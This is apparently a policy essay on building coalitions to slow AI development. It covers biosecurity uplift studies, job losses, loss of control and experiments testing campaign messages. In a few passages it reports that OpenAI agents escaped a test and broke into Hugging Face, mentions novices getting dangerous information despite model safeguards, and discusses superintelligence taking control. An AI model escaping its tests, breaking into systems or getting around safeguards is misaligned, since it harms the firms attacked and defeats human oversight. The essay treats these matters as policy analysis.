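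So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain. On the other hand, the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker could practise for longer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

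AI helped far more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems. They found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question and no AI. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

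One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory skill comes from practice, which text can't replace. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another in transcripts from the trial, where the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial today might find a larger effect, though the risk of an outbreak might not rise in proportion. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, an outbreak caused by humans would be twice as likely.

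Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because trained researchers already have the practical skills that Hong and colleagues' participants lacked. Anthropic recently disclosed five cases of prohibited use that could have supported work on biological weapons, according to *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. All the users were researchers outside the United States, and the company closed their accounts. The cases don't show that anyone was planning an attack, since legitimate medical research can look very similar to weapons work.

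A delay would be useful here because governments know fairly well what to do with the time. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences and find out who the customer is. The United States has imposed new rules on such orders, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a *Science* article picked up by Homeland Security Newswire. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The article also cites the research organisation RAND, which warns that no single safeguard will be enough and recommends several, including restricted access to models, screening of materials and detection of misuse.

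However, a pause on the largest training runs would not affect some of the dangers. A fairly small model trained on genetic data can already design viruses that infect bacteria. A pause also cannot recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run in private. For both kinds of model, governments would have to rely on controlling the DNA and equipment needed to make viruses.

### Lost jobs

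How much harm automation does to workers depends partly on how fast it happens. Suppose a company wants to halve its call centre staff, and 10% of them leave each year for their own reasons. If the company takes seven years and replaces nobody who leaves, it doesn't have to dismiss anyone, because only 48% of the original staff will remain (0.9⁷). If it takes two years, 81% will remain, and it will have to dismiss 31% of the original staff.

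A slower pace also gives students time to choose another profession and unions time to bargain over who gets the savings. But customers wait longer for cheaper services, and patients wait longer for any medicines AI would help find. Whether workers as a whole gain from a delay depends on how many jobs AI would destroy and create, and economists disagree about both numbers.

A pause on training might not slow job losses much at first, because many employers could spend years automating work that today's models can already do. A delay may also be too short to solve the problem in the long run. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers the possibility that AI and robots could eventually replace all human labour at a competitive cost. People would then need some income other than wages, however long the change took.

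Governments can help workers more directly with retraining, unemployment benefits and stronger bargaining rights. They could also collect better evidence. Since 1 October, employers in Connecticut have had to disclose in their official layoff notices whether AI was involved (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). These disclosures won't save anyone's job, and they may be unreliable, since some employers might hide AI's role and others might blame AI for their own bad planning. But even rough numbers would help legislators decide how much retraining to pay for.

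### Loss of control

If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, delaying it helps only if people learn how in the meantime. Suppose researchers need eight more years to learn this and companies will build superintelligence in five. A two-year delay would then not prevent a disaster, but a four-year delay might. Nobody knows how long the researchers or the companies will actually take. Someone who thinks that researchers are close to a solution, or that they will never find one, has less reason to want a delay of a few years than someone whose view is in between.

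If companies moved their safety staff to other products during a pause, nobody would be better prepared when it ended. Chip makers would also keep producing chips, so a company could start a much larger training run as soon as the pause was over, which would undo some of the delay. A pause might also slow safety research, which depends partly on access to the newest models, though researchers would still have plenty to study in existing ones.

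Competitors that refuse to pause are the other difficulty. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of such a competitor and stops for a year. The competitor catches up after six months and carries on, so the world reaches the next level of capability only six months later than it would have, and the company that refused to pause gets there first. The delay would be longer if the competitor had been copying the leader, because it would have nothing new to copy.

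In a 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that campaigns against AI companies would mostly slow "the companies most capable of feeling shame", which were also the most willing to take precautions. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that a long enough delay could change the answer by giving researchers time to do much better. He suggested that safety advocates might join unions, civil libertarians and people worried about algorithmic fairness to demand laws that slow everyone. A national law would slow the less careful American companies, but China would still have to agree to slow down.

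People who fear a loss of control probably can't get the law they want without slowing AI, though people who campaign against bias can. Some measures would address loss of control more directly than a slowdown, such as isolating models better during tests and requiring an inspector's approval before a large training run. But inspections take time, and an inspector who finds a serious problem has to stop the run.

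| Harm | What slowing AI would do | More direct remedy | Confidence about the effect of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Almost nothing for people whom existing software already assesses | Bias tests and anti-discrimination law | High |
| Harm to children from chatbots | Little, apart from delaying more persuasive chatbots | Age checks and rules on how chatbots respond | Fairly high |
| Biological weapons | Give governments time to build defences | DNA screening and restricted access to models | Medium |
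| Lost jobs | Spread the losses over more years and postpone the gains | Retraining, benefits and bargaining rights | Low |
| Loss of control | Help if researchers use the time and rivals slow down too | Secure testing and inspections before training | Low, because both conditions are uncertain |

Assessing each harm separately may understate the benefit of slowing AI. Bales argues that the harms could interact and do much more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, people who have just lost their jobs might be more receptive to disinformation, which could then make it harder for voters to agree on how to help the unemployed. If so, a slower pace would give governments a better chance of dealing with one problem before the next arrived. Bales claims only that such a chain is plausible enough to investigate, so this is a modest point in favour of slowing AI.

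### A training pause, a data-centre moratorium or a deployment ban

Members who would all gain from slower AI may still want to slow different activities. A pause on training the most capable models would mainly help people who fear a loss of control or biological weapons. Companies could keep selling the models they already have, so a call-centre worker could still lose her job to one. The companies might even put more effort into sales while they had no new model to prepare.

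A moratorium on new data centres would most help the people who would have lived next to one. It would also limit the computing power available for AI, which would slow both training and deployment. But existing data centres would keep running, and a company short of computing power could reserve them for training and serve fewer customers. Training, the work that most worries campaigners against superintelligence, would then continue despite the moratorium. Companies could also build abroad, and the electricians' union would oppose the moratorium.

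A ban on deployment could directly protect workers, applicants and children. Legislators could forbid companion chatbots for minors or keep driverless lorries off the roads, as the Teamsters want. But a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test, so a rule about public releases wouldn't have stopped them.

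A coalition could demand all three, but it would lose supporters by combining them in a package. If it demands only one, some members will be campaigning for a law that does little for them.

### Dividing the coalition by remedy

One conclusion is that advocates should form coalitions around the laws they need instead of trying to agree on slowing AI. In October the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the child-safety group Fairplay jointly asked Colorado for stronger rules on automated decisions and chatbots. People who fear losing control of AI could work with biosecurity experts to seek limits on AI training.

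State laws are already divided in a similar way. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) describes one group of laws for the companies that build the most advanced models and another for particular uses such as companion chatbots and deepfakes. Colorado's act on automated decisions fits neither group, but it doesn't regulate the pace of development either.

If advocates divided by remedy, a civil rights group wouldn't spend years on a training pause that wouldn't help its members. The division would mostly disadvantage people who want the pause, because their law is harder to pass and they would lose many of the groups that can show legislators someone who has already been hurt.

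### Measures that serve several harms

Others conclude that the coalition should stay together and ask for measures that help most of its members. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* supports this approach, listing competitive pressure and limited accountability among the root causes that both ethics and safety advocates want to address. Independent audits, liability and incident reporting could reduce these problems, though they wouldn't help every member equally.

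Different kinds of AI audit need different experts. An auditor of hiring software compares how often it rejects different groups, while an auditor of a frontier model might test whether it deceives users or gives useful advice about weapons. Campaigners can still jointly call for a law that gives auditors access to companies' systems and stops companies from choosing auditors who depend on their goodwill.

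Whether audits slow AI depends on when they happen. If a company needs an auditor's approval before it trains or releases a model, the audit can delay the model. A yearly check on whether the company follows its own safety plan probably won't. In September, six leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes independent outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026). The companies presumably didn't expect the accord to delay them much.

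Liability helps people who can prove that a company injured them. Colorado's act voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of software, so that the company has a reason to check the software first. Similarly, if a developer had to pay for the damage when its AI agent broke into another firm's computers, it would have more reason to isolate its tests, which might prevent a worse accident later. But liability would do little for a union, because an employer who replaces a worker with AI has usually done nothing unlawful.

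Incident reporting could serve the most members. A single public office could collect reports of chatbots that encouraged self-harm, hiring software that rejected too many older applicants, and agents that escaped from their tests. Connecticut's layoff notices do something similar for jobs. With a reporting law, the public would no longer depend on a company's willingness to disclose biological weapons cases like Anthropic's five.

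Reporting incidents doesn't slow AI by itself, which is probably why companies resist it less than a pause. It could still help people who want a pause, because a legislator who has read official reports of ten AI escapes in a year has a stronger reason to vote for a pause than one who has only heard predictions.

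## What experiments on AI messages show

Legislators are more likely to vote for a pause if their voters ask for one, so campaigners have begun to test which arguments would persuade people to ask. In two recent tests, warnings of extinction motivated people less than any other argument. Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk to the public about jobs, children or the environment instead. They may be right, but the lowest-ranked message can still win supporters, and neither test compared giving one reason with giving several.

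### How Americans ranked 18 messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The respondents came from online panels and answered on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers weighted the sample by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election to make it resemble the country.

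The study used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message came up about three times per person and roughly 3,500 times overall.

The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Scores range from −1 for a message always chosen as worst to 1 for a message always chosen as best. Researchers like making people choose because it prevents them from calling everything important, as they often do when they rate messages one at a time.

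Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and all three got similar results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly because of Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People were more likely to pick the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

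Three messages are a small sample for judging a theme. One of the mental health messages was a line from someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. It did so badly that the theme's average would have been about zero without it. A badly written message could also have lowered the existential risk theme's average, although that theme did poorly with most groups.

#### Why a ranking doesn't measure persuasion

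MaxDiff measures which messages people prefer, but not whether any message changed anyone's mind. Suppose Anna and Ben would not sign a petition without first hearing an argument, and four messages would affect them as follows.

| Message | Chance that Anna signs after reading it | Chance that Ben signs after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 60% | 6% |
| Children | 50% | 5% |
| Weapons | 40% | 4% |
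| Extinction | 30% | 3% |

Anna and Ben would both choose jobs as the best message and extinction as the worst, so MaxDiff would give the same scores for a country full of Annas as for a country full of Bens. Yet in the country of Annas, a campaign about extinction would win over three people in ten. Each MaxDiff question also has people pick exactly one best and one worst message, so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would persuade people.

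The same answers could help show whether different messages appeal to different people, which matters more to a coalition. Market researchers often use MaxDiff to find the set of messages that gives as many people as possible at least one they like. If the people who ranked extinction highly were mostly unmoved by jobs and children, a campaign could gain supporters by including extinction despite its low average. Trippenbach and colleagues report averages for themes and demographic groups, which can't show whether this is the case.

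Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public with AI's risks. The other two work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper names no funder. Its authors take the danger of extinction seriously and want to build public support for laws that would reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last.

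#### Two explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid messages about extinction partly because they dislike being reminded of death. They also say that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress hard to imagine. Finally, they say people find it easier to think about dangers that resemble something in their own lives. A parent, for example, can imagine losing a child to suicide but has nothing to compare with a superintelligence. The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these habits of thought explain reactions to AI.

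A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will kill everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which the public considered catastrophe from AI unlikely. The difference matters to campaigners because better evidence of the danger should make the message more effective if people are doubtful, but might make them avoid the thought of death even more if they are already avoiding it.

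### The British trial of 11 arguments

Social Change Lab's trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring how arguments affect people. The group registered its plan in advance and used random assignment to test 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults. According to the group's own short account, included in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), AI's environmental effects were the strongest predictor of willingness to act. On the trial's index, environmental harm reportedly scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

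The best argument has a score of exactly 100, so the index probably compares each argument with the best one. The scores are not percentages of people, and if they are relative, they don't show how large the effects were. Suppose the extinction argument's score of 14 means it had 14% of the environmental argument's effect. If the environmental argument raised willingness to act by 7 points on some scale, the extinction argument raised it by about 1 point. If the environmental argument raised it by 50 points, the extinction argument raised it by 7, which many campaigns would consider a very good result.

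The trial also included a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of the participants signed. Counting signatures is a better measure than asking people what they might do, but the overall total doesn't show which arguments led people to sign, or how many would have signed without reading any. If each participant read one argument, each argument had about 300 readers. With groups of that size and a signing rate of around 25%, chance alone could make the rates for two arguments differ by almost 7 percentage points.

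Anger was the emotion most closely linked to action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This link isn't enough to conclude that campaigners should make people angry. Researchers can't randomly assign emotions as they can arguments, so people already inclined to act may have been angrier to begin with.

#### Why the two rankings differ

Jobs came first in the American test but scored only 58 in Britain. The countries may differ, but the two tests also used different lists of arguments. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test environmental harm, which won in Britain, and the British trial had no separate argument about children, a topic that did very well in America. Jobs might have come second or third in America too if the list had included AI's use of water and electricity.

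Concern about jobs may also lead to less action than concern about a data centre. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their work but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A data centre gives them something nearby to oppose. Gallup found earlier in 2026 that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who would oppose a nuclear power plant. Opponents of data centres most often cited environmental damage and the lack of community consent.

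The news also affects such rankings. In the week when the British press widely covered sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company, more of Social Change Lab's participants wrote angrily about child safety in their open-ended answers. A ranking from that week could differ from one taken a month later.

Social Change Lab might have a stake in the environmental result, though there is no sign that this affected the trial. In a funding application on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors, it listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its supporters in the previous year. That fund has since moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 for the whole research programme and planned experiments in both Britain and America. An American experiment would be valuable because it could test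 messages about environmental harm and messages about children on the same people.

### Unpopular messages can still win supporters

Neither ranking shows that talking about extinction puts people off regulation, and an experiment on 1,200 Americans suggests the opposite. One group read a frightening article about existential risk from AI, another read a more hopeful one, and a third read a mixture of the two. All three articles increased support for regulating AI compared with a control group.

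The hopeful article increased support for regulation the most, partly because its readers were more confident that regulation would work. But the frightening article most increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for the pause was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more hope. Two campaigners who both worry about extinction might therefore choose different articles if one wants a regulator and the other wants a pause.

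The British and American rankings covered action on AI in general, not slowing it specifically. Someone angry about the water that data centres use may sign a petition for regulation and still see no reason to stop OpenAI training a model where water is plentiful. An online experiment by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, and his colleagues has the same limitation. Negative messages about AI and the environment increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies, and it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. These results support environmental campaigning, but a government could respond by requiring cleaner electricity without slowing AI development.

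*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in America, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story raised readers' concern, but stories about an identifiable person raised it more than stories built on statistics. Readers found the stories about a person more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference.

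Extinction is at a disadvantage here because it has no victims yet. A story about one character might help, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation. For jobs and children, plain statements of the danger did better than appeals to consensus or vivid storytelling. However, their messages were only about a line long, and the therapist in the least successful one was too undeveloped for readers to care about. A full story about a named child gives people much more to respond to.

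A ranking averaged over the whole public may also be the wrong guide for a campaign that needs a few committed activists. Seismic divided respondents in five countries into 20 groups by their attitudes and looked for groups that were both worried about AI and likely to act. One group, the World Guardians, votes and signs petitions more than most people. Of its members, 57% worry about AI in warfare and 54% about AI in politics, and many see AI as an addition to the dangers to society they already worried about. A message about catastrophe could appeal to them even though it doesn't appeal to the average American. MaxDiff scores for such groups would be more useful to PauseAI than another national average.

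### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Critics of the 2023 statements feared that talk of extinction would distract people from the harms AI was already doing. This effect is called crowding out, in which one concern loses attention or political effort to another. If the critics were right, a coalition would hurt some of its members whenever it mentioned extinction.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments on a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, and a third group read about its benefits.

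The headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were already considerably more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is the best evidence on whether extinction stories distract the public, and it counts against the critics. But their complaint was also partly about committee time and grants. People taking a survey can worry about two things at once, while committee time and grants are limited, and an experiment with headlines can't show who gets them. A single session also can't show the effect of reading about extinction every week for years.

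There is a little evidence that attention to one harm can spread to others. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked after the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, but searches for "AI regulation" hardly changed. In August 2025 newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply, and searches for regulation and extinction rose with them.

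This fits the idea that a parent who starts with one tragedy may go on to ask wider questions. But nobody knows who typed the searches or why. Some of those who looked up regulation were probably journalists and lawyers. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that search data is volatile and doesn't predict lasting political activity.

### Several reasons in one message

None of these experiments tested whether a message with one reason persuades more people than a message with several. Jobs did better than extinction, but that doesn't show whether a campaigner should write "AI threatens jobs" or "AI threatens jobs, children and human survival". Diffusion tested five policy messages on British adults, but only one by one, so its results can't answer this either. Older research on other subjects gives some idea of what to expect.

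#### When more arguments help

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published two experiments on whether people are persuaded by the number of arguments or by their quality. In one, American students read a proposal to make all students pass a comprehensive exam before they could graduate. The text contained three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak. Some students believed the exam might affect them, while others believed it would start too late to do so.

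Students who had nothing at stake in a proposal for an exam were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. They seem to have treated the length of the list as a sign that the proposal was sensible. Students who might have to take the exam read more carefully. For them, nine strong arguments were more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments were less persuasive than three weak ones.

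The other experiment is closer to the choice that AI campaigners face. Students read three strong arguments, three weak ones or all six. Those with little at stake were persuaded most by all six, but those with more at stake were no more persuaded by all six than by the three strong ones.

If people respond to arguments about AI as students did to arguments about a university exam, a long list should work on someone who glances at a petition on her phone. It should work less well on a legislator's assistant who has to recommend how to vote and will check each paragraph for mistakes. Campaigners could reasonably use a longer list in public and only their best two or three arguments in a briefing. But the exam findings may not apply to AI, because human extinction is a much more serious matter and people disagree about whether the risk is real.

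#### When more arguments hurt

Adding a weak argument to a strong one can also make a message less persuasive, if readers average the strength of the arguments instead of adding it up. Suppose a reader would rate three arguments for a pause at 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. A message with all three would impress her most if she adds the ratings, but if she averages them, it gets a 6, which is lower than the 8 she would give the first argument on its own.

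Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar found something close to averaging in six experiments on about 3,000 Americans, published in 2017. They studied drug advertisements, which have to mention side effects in the United States. Some participants learned only about a drug's serious side effects, while others learned about the same serious side effects and some minor ones. The people given the longer list thought the side effects were less severe overall and found the drug more attractive.

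A letter that warns about extinction and then complains that chatbots make homework too easy might have the same problem. The complaint about homework gives readers a reason to think the writer's worries are, on the whole, fairly ordinary. This gives some support to the decision by Yudkowsky and Soares's followers to keep other harms out of their briefings.

But which argument is weak depends on the reader. Someone who already fears superintelligence may think less of a letter that includes a paragraph on electricity prices. Someone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction may stop taking that paragraph seriously once she reaches the one on extinction. The drug company's customers were also judging how bad a list of effects was, whereas a voter is deciding whether to support a law. She may need only one good reason to support it and skip the other arguments.

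#### An experiment that would compare them

Researchers could test this directly with one demand, for instance that no company may start a large training run until an inspector has approved it, and three reasons for it, such as job loss, harm to children and extinction. Eight groups of participants would each read the demand with a different combination of the reasons, from none to all three. A ninth group should read a single reason written at the length of all three, since a longer message might persuade more people just because they spend more time reading it.

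The most important comparison would be between all three reasons and whichever single reason did best. If 25% of readers sign a petition after reading the best single reason and 30% sign after reading all three, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An experiment with nine groups would need about 11,000 people, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi had. Detecting a difference of three points instead of five would require about 3,400 people per group, nearly as many as in Social Change Lab's entire trial.

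Another group could choose which reason to read about, as in a coalition where a union talks to its members about jobs and a parents' group talks about children. If this group signed most often, campaigners would do better to share a demand and send different messages than to put every reason in one letter.

The participants should also read an opposing reply, because AI companies will respond. A message about extinction might do well until somebody says that China won't pause, whereas one about children might lose little support after that reply. Researchers could ask the participants a month later whether they still support the demand. They should also ask how much the participants trusted the sender, which would show whether one implausible reason had made the others less convincing. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, has criticised campaigners for testing messages, but a test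 like this could equally lead them to drop an argument.

### What polls say about concern

Many people tell pollsters they are worried about AI. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, researchers at King's College London found that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about its economic effects, and six in ten thought it would destroy more jobs than it created. One in five expected it to lead to civil unrest, and 41% were afraid of it. Only 24% thought it was good for humanity, while 39% disagreed.

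In 2025 Gallup reported that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. This is better evidence for campaigners than answers to a general question about worry, because the question included a drawback. But the rules it described might slow AI only as a side effect, and someone could support them without wanting a pause.

Worrying about AI also doesn't make it a priority for people. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A politician who ignores AI will slightly annoy most of her voters but may lose very few of them. Campaigners could connect three of those four problems with AI, which is a reason to talk about jobs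 to people who already care about unemployment.

#### Did fear of losing control fall?

Campaigners have cited Seismic's survey for two incompatible claims about the fear that people will lose control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern has held steady at around 60%, citing both Seismic and a survey the British government published in 2023. Others say Seismic found that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If that were true, it would suggest that campaigns about extinction had failed, or even backfired.

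Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so the figure from two years earlier probably comes from another organization's survey, perhaps the British government's. Comparing the two surveys is risky. More people will say they are worried about losing control of AI when asked about that alone than when picking their main worries from a list. A different mix of countries could also change the figure a lot.

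The steady version is somewhat more believable, because two of its writers work at Seismic and know its data. They also reported steady concern even though a collapse would have helped their argument that messages about extinction don't work. But neither version shows a trend unless someone asked the same question in the same countries both times, so campaigners should not cite either as evidence of one.

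DIGIT reports that a British survey first run in 2022–23 found, when it was repeated, that concern had grown about all six uses of AI it asked about both times. People worried about relying too much on the technology, about mistakes and about decisions that nobody explains. Half of respondents felt that decisions about AI didn't represent their views and values. The survey doesn't show whether fear of extinction also rose.

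#### After the incidents of 2026

Both rankings of messages, and the King's College poll, came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A real escape should help campaigners if people rated messages about extinction low because it seemed far-fetched, but it will help less if people don't want to think about dying. Nobody died in the attack, and a break-in at a software company may move people less than the death of one teenager. Trippenbach and colleagues could find out whether the attack changed the ratings by showing the same 18 messages to a new sample, which took them two days the first time.

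## How a broad coalition can lose trust or its priorities

A campaigner who tests messages learns which ones win signatures, but she also gives her opponents something to attack. If she talks about AI's water use this year because the extinction message did badly in a survey last year, people may doubt that she cares about water.

### Saying whatever works

Andrew Ng, who runs an AI education company, doubts the sincerity of much of the movement. In his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he says he respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. He cites a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's trial, in which the extinction argument did badly. He expects the "anti-AI coalition" to switch to arguments about warfare and the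 environment.

Ng takes the harms seriously, and says he finds AI in warfare alarming. But he thinks one-sided campaigns produce bad laws. He compares them to oil companies' efforts to make people afraid of nuclear power, and blames those efforts for millions of deaths from air pollution. So when someone argues against AI, he asks whether they hold a consistent position or are "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public at a given moment".

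Consistency is a fair test for one organisation but not for a coalition. If a teachers' union talks about children in March and ControlAI talks about extinction in April, neither has changed its argument. Ng would have a better case against a single group that warned of extinction in 2023, then read the polls and began campaigning about rivers in 2026. He doesn't name a group that has done this.

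A group that changed its emphasis might have cared about both problems all along. Its response to an offer to solve the problem it talks about is better evidence of its motives. Suppose a group objects to a data centre's water use, and the company offers to cool the building without drinking water. The group will want to see the plans if it cares about water, but will look for another objection if it only wants to stop AI training. The neighbours who joined because of the water will probably notice if it does the latter.

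Ng learned of the British study from AI Panic, a newsletter by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had made a related charge in Techdirt's *2024* (2024). She called recruitment at elite universities "bait-and-switch", because groups attract students who want to help the poor or animals and then steer them towards AI risk. Students can change their minds for good reasons, so the charge is fair only if the organisers hid where they hoped the students would end up.

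#### Sherman's side roads

John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, fears extinction most but recommends starting with other concerns. "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," he told Transformer. He wants safety advocates to seek out people who worry about their children or about data centres, and to recruit ordinary people who can talk to their own communities. He thinks advocates who refuse to do this are stuck.

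Sherman said this to a journalist under his own name, so he isn't hiding his aim. But a father who comes to a town meeting about chatbots probably hasn't read the interview. Sherman can honestly open with chatbots if he worries about them too, but he would be misleading the father if he let him think that a law would protect his daughter when it wouldn't. A pause in training would leave today's chatbots on sale, so a campaigner who uses teenage suicides to collect signatures for a pause should tell parents that they also need a separate law on chatbots.

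*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* defends choosing an opening to suit the audience, arguing that people won't organise or vote unless campaigners "meet them where they are". This is honest as long as the speaker raises the risk of extinction before asking for a signature. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* similarly recommends that advocates admit they have an agenda and explain it.

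People leave coalitions when they discover an undisclosed interest. In 2026, some child-safety groups quit the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition after learning that OpenAI was funding it, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. They had presumably agreed with its stated aims when they joined.

Politicians may be harder to fool than parents. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (2025), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI politics, describes how AI policy groups reacted to Donald Trump's return to power. Many that had used left-of-centre language began to promise that their proposals would "beat China". Leicht thinks that Republican staff saw through this, that groups which had passed for neutral experts now looked like political actors, and that Democrats might remember the switch when they returned to office. This is an informed observer's judgement,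 and he names no group that lost access this way. But García Martínez also found in Westminster that politicians compare what they are told.

### One word with several meanings

A coalition can also mislead its own members without anyone intending to. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, noticed how this happens when he talked to about thirty people, mostly academics, about consciousness between 2008 and 2018. He usually spent one to three hours with each person, asking whether they were conscious, how they could tell, and what exactly they were noticing in themselves.

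In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), Critch lists 17 kinds of answer people gave when he asked what they meant by "consciousness". Some meant the mind's ability to examine itself, while others meant being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, or sensing where their limbs are. When he told them what other people had said, more than 80% seemed surprised. Yet nearly all of them considered consciousness valuable, so they could have agreed that conscious beings deserve protection without agreeing on which beings those are.

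Critch calls this a conflationary alliance. It is large because its members confuse several ideas, each of which would attract a smaller group on its own. Anyone who insists on a definition threatens to split the alliance, so its members tend to avoid defining the term, sometimes deliberately and sometimes out of habit. Alliances that do this also last longer. In one of Critch's invented dialogues, Bob tells Alice not to eat pigs because they are conscious. Alice keeps eating her pork chop and answers that consciousness is mysterious and, she believes, unique to humans.

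Critch worked from memory with few notes, a method some readers of his post criticised. It weakens his conclusions about consciousness more than it weakens the concept, which one of those critics still found valuable.

Members of a conflationary alliance think they share a reason, but they may not have agreed to do anything. This differs from Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, in which people have agreed on what to do and know that their reasons differ.

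"AI safety" is a likely example, though Critch only mentions "safety" as a possible case and doesn't argue for it. People could all sign a letter asking for safe AI and mean different things by it. A parent may mean that a chatbot won't encourage her son to hurt himself, a hospital manager that software will recommend the right dose, and a researcher that AI can't take control from people. A man the police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software could also call that a safety problem, and he might resent anyone who uses the word only for extinction.

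Each of them could also watch a government grant the request and get nothing.

| What a member means by "AI safety" | A law that would provide it | What the law could leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting children | Age checks for chatbots | A company training a model it can't control |
| Reliable products | Accuracy tests before sale | An accurate model that helps someone make a weapon |
| Preventing a takeover | Inspections before large training runs | Chatbots already on sale |

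Bernie Sanders and the New York congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on data-centre construction that would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, ensure AI is "safe and effective". As Transformer points out, the bill defines neither word. A later Congress could pass a law on chatbots and declare the condition met without addressing extinction, which Sanders had talked about at length when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez, by contrast, used the word "existential" to describe immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

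Opponents of regulation can exploit the same ambiguity. Leicht predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026) that they would try to attach pre-emption to a child-safety bill, because few politicians want to vote against protecting children in an election year. Such a law could improve safety as parents understand it while cancelling state rules on the most powerful models. Leicht also told ChinaTalk, in *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, that strict rules for models sold to the public may push companies to keep their best models for internal use. The public would then see safer products, while companies would have a stronger incentive to use dangerous models internally.

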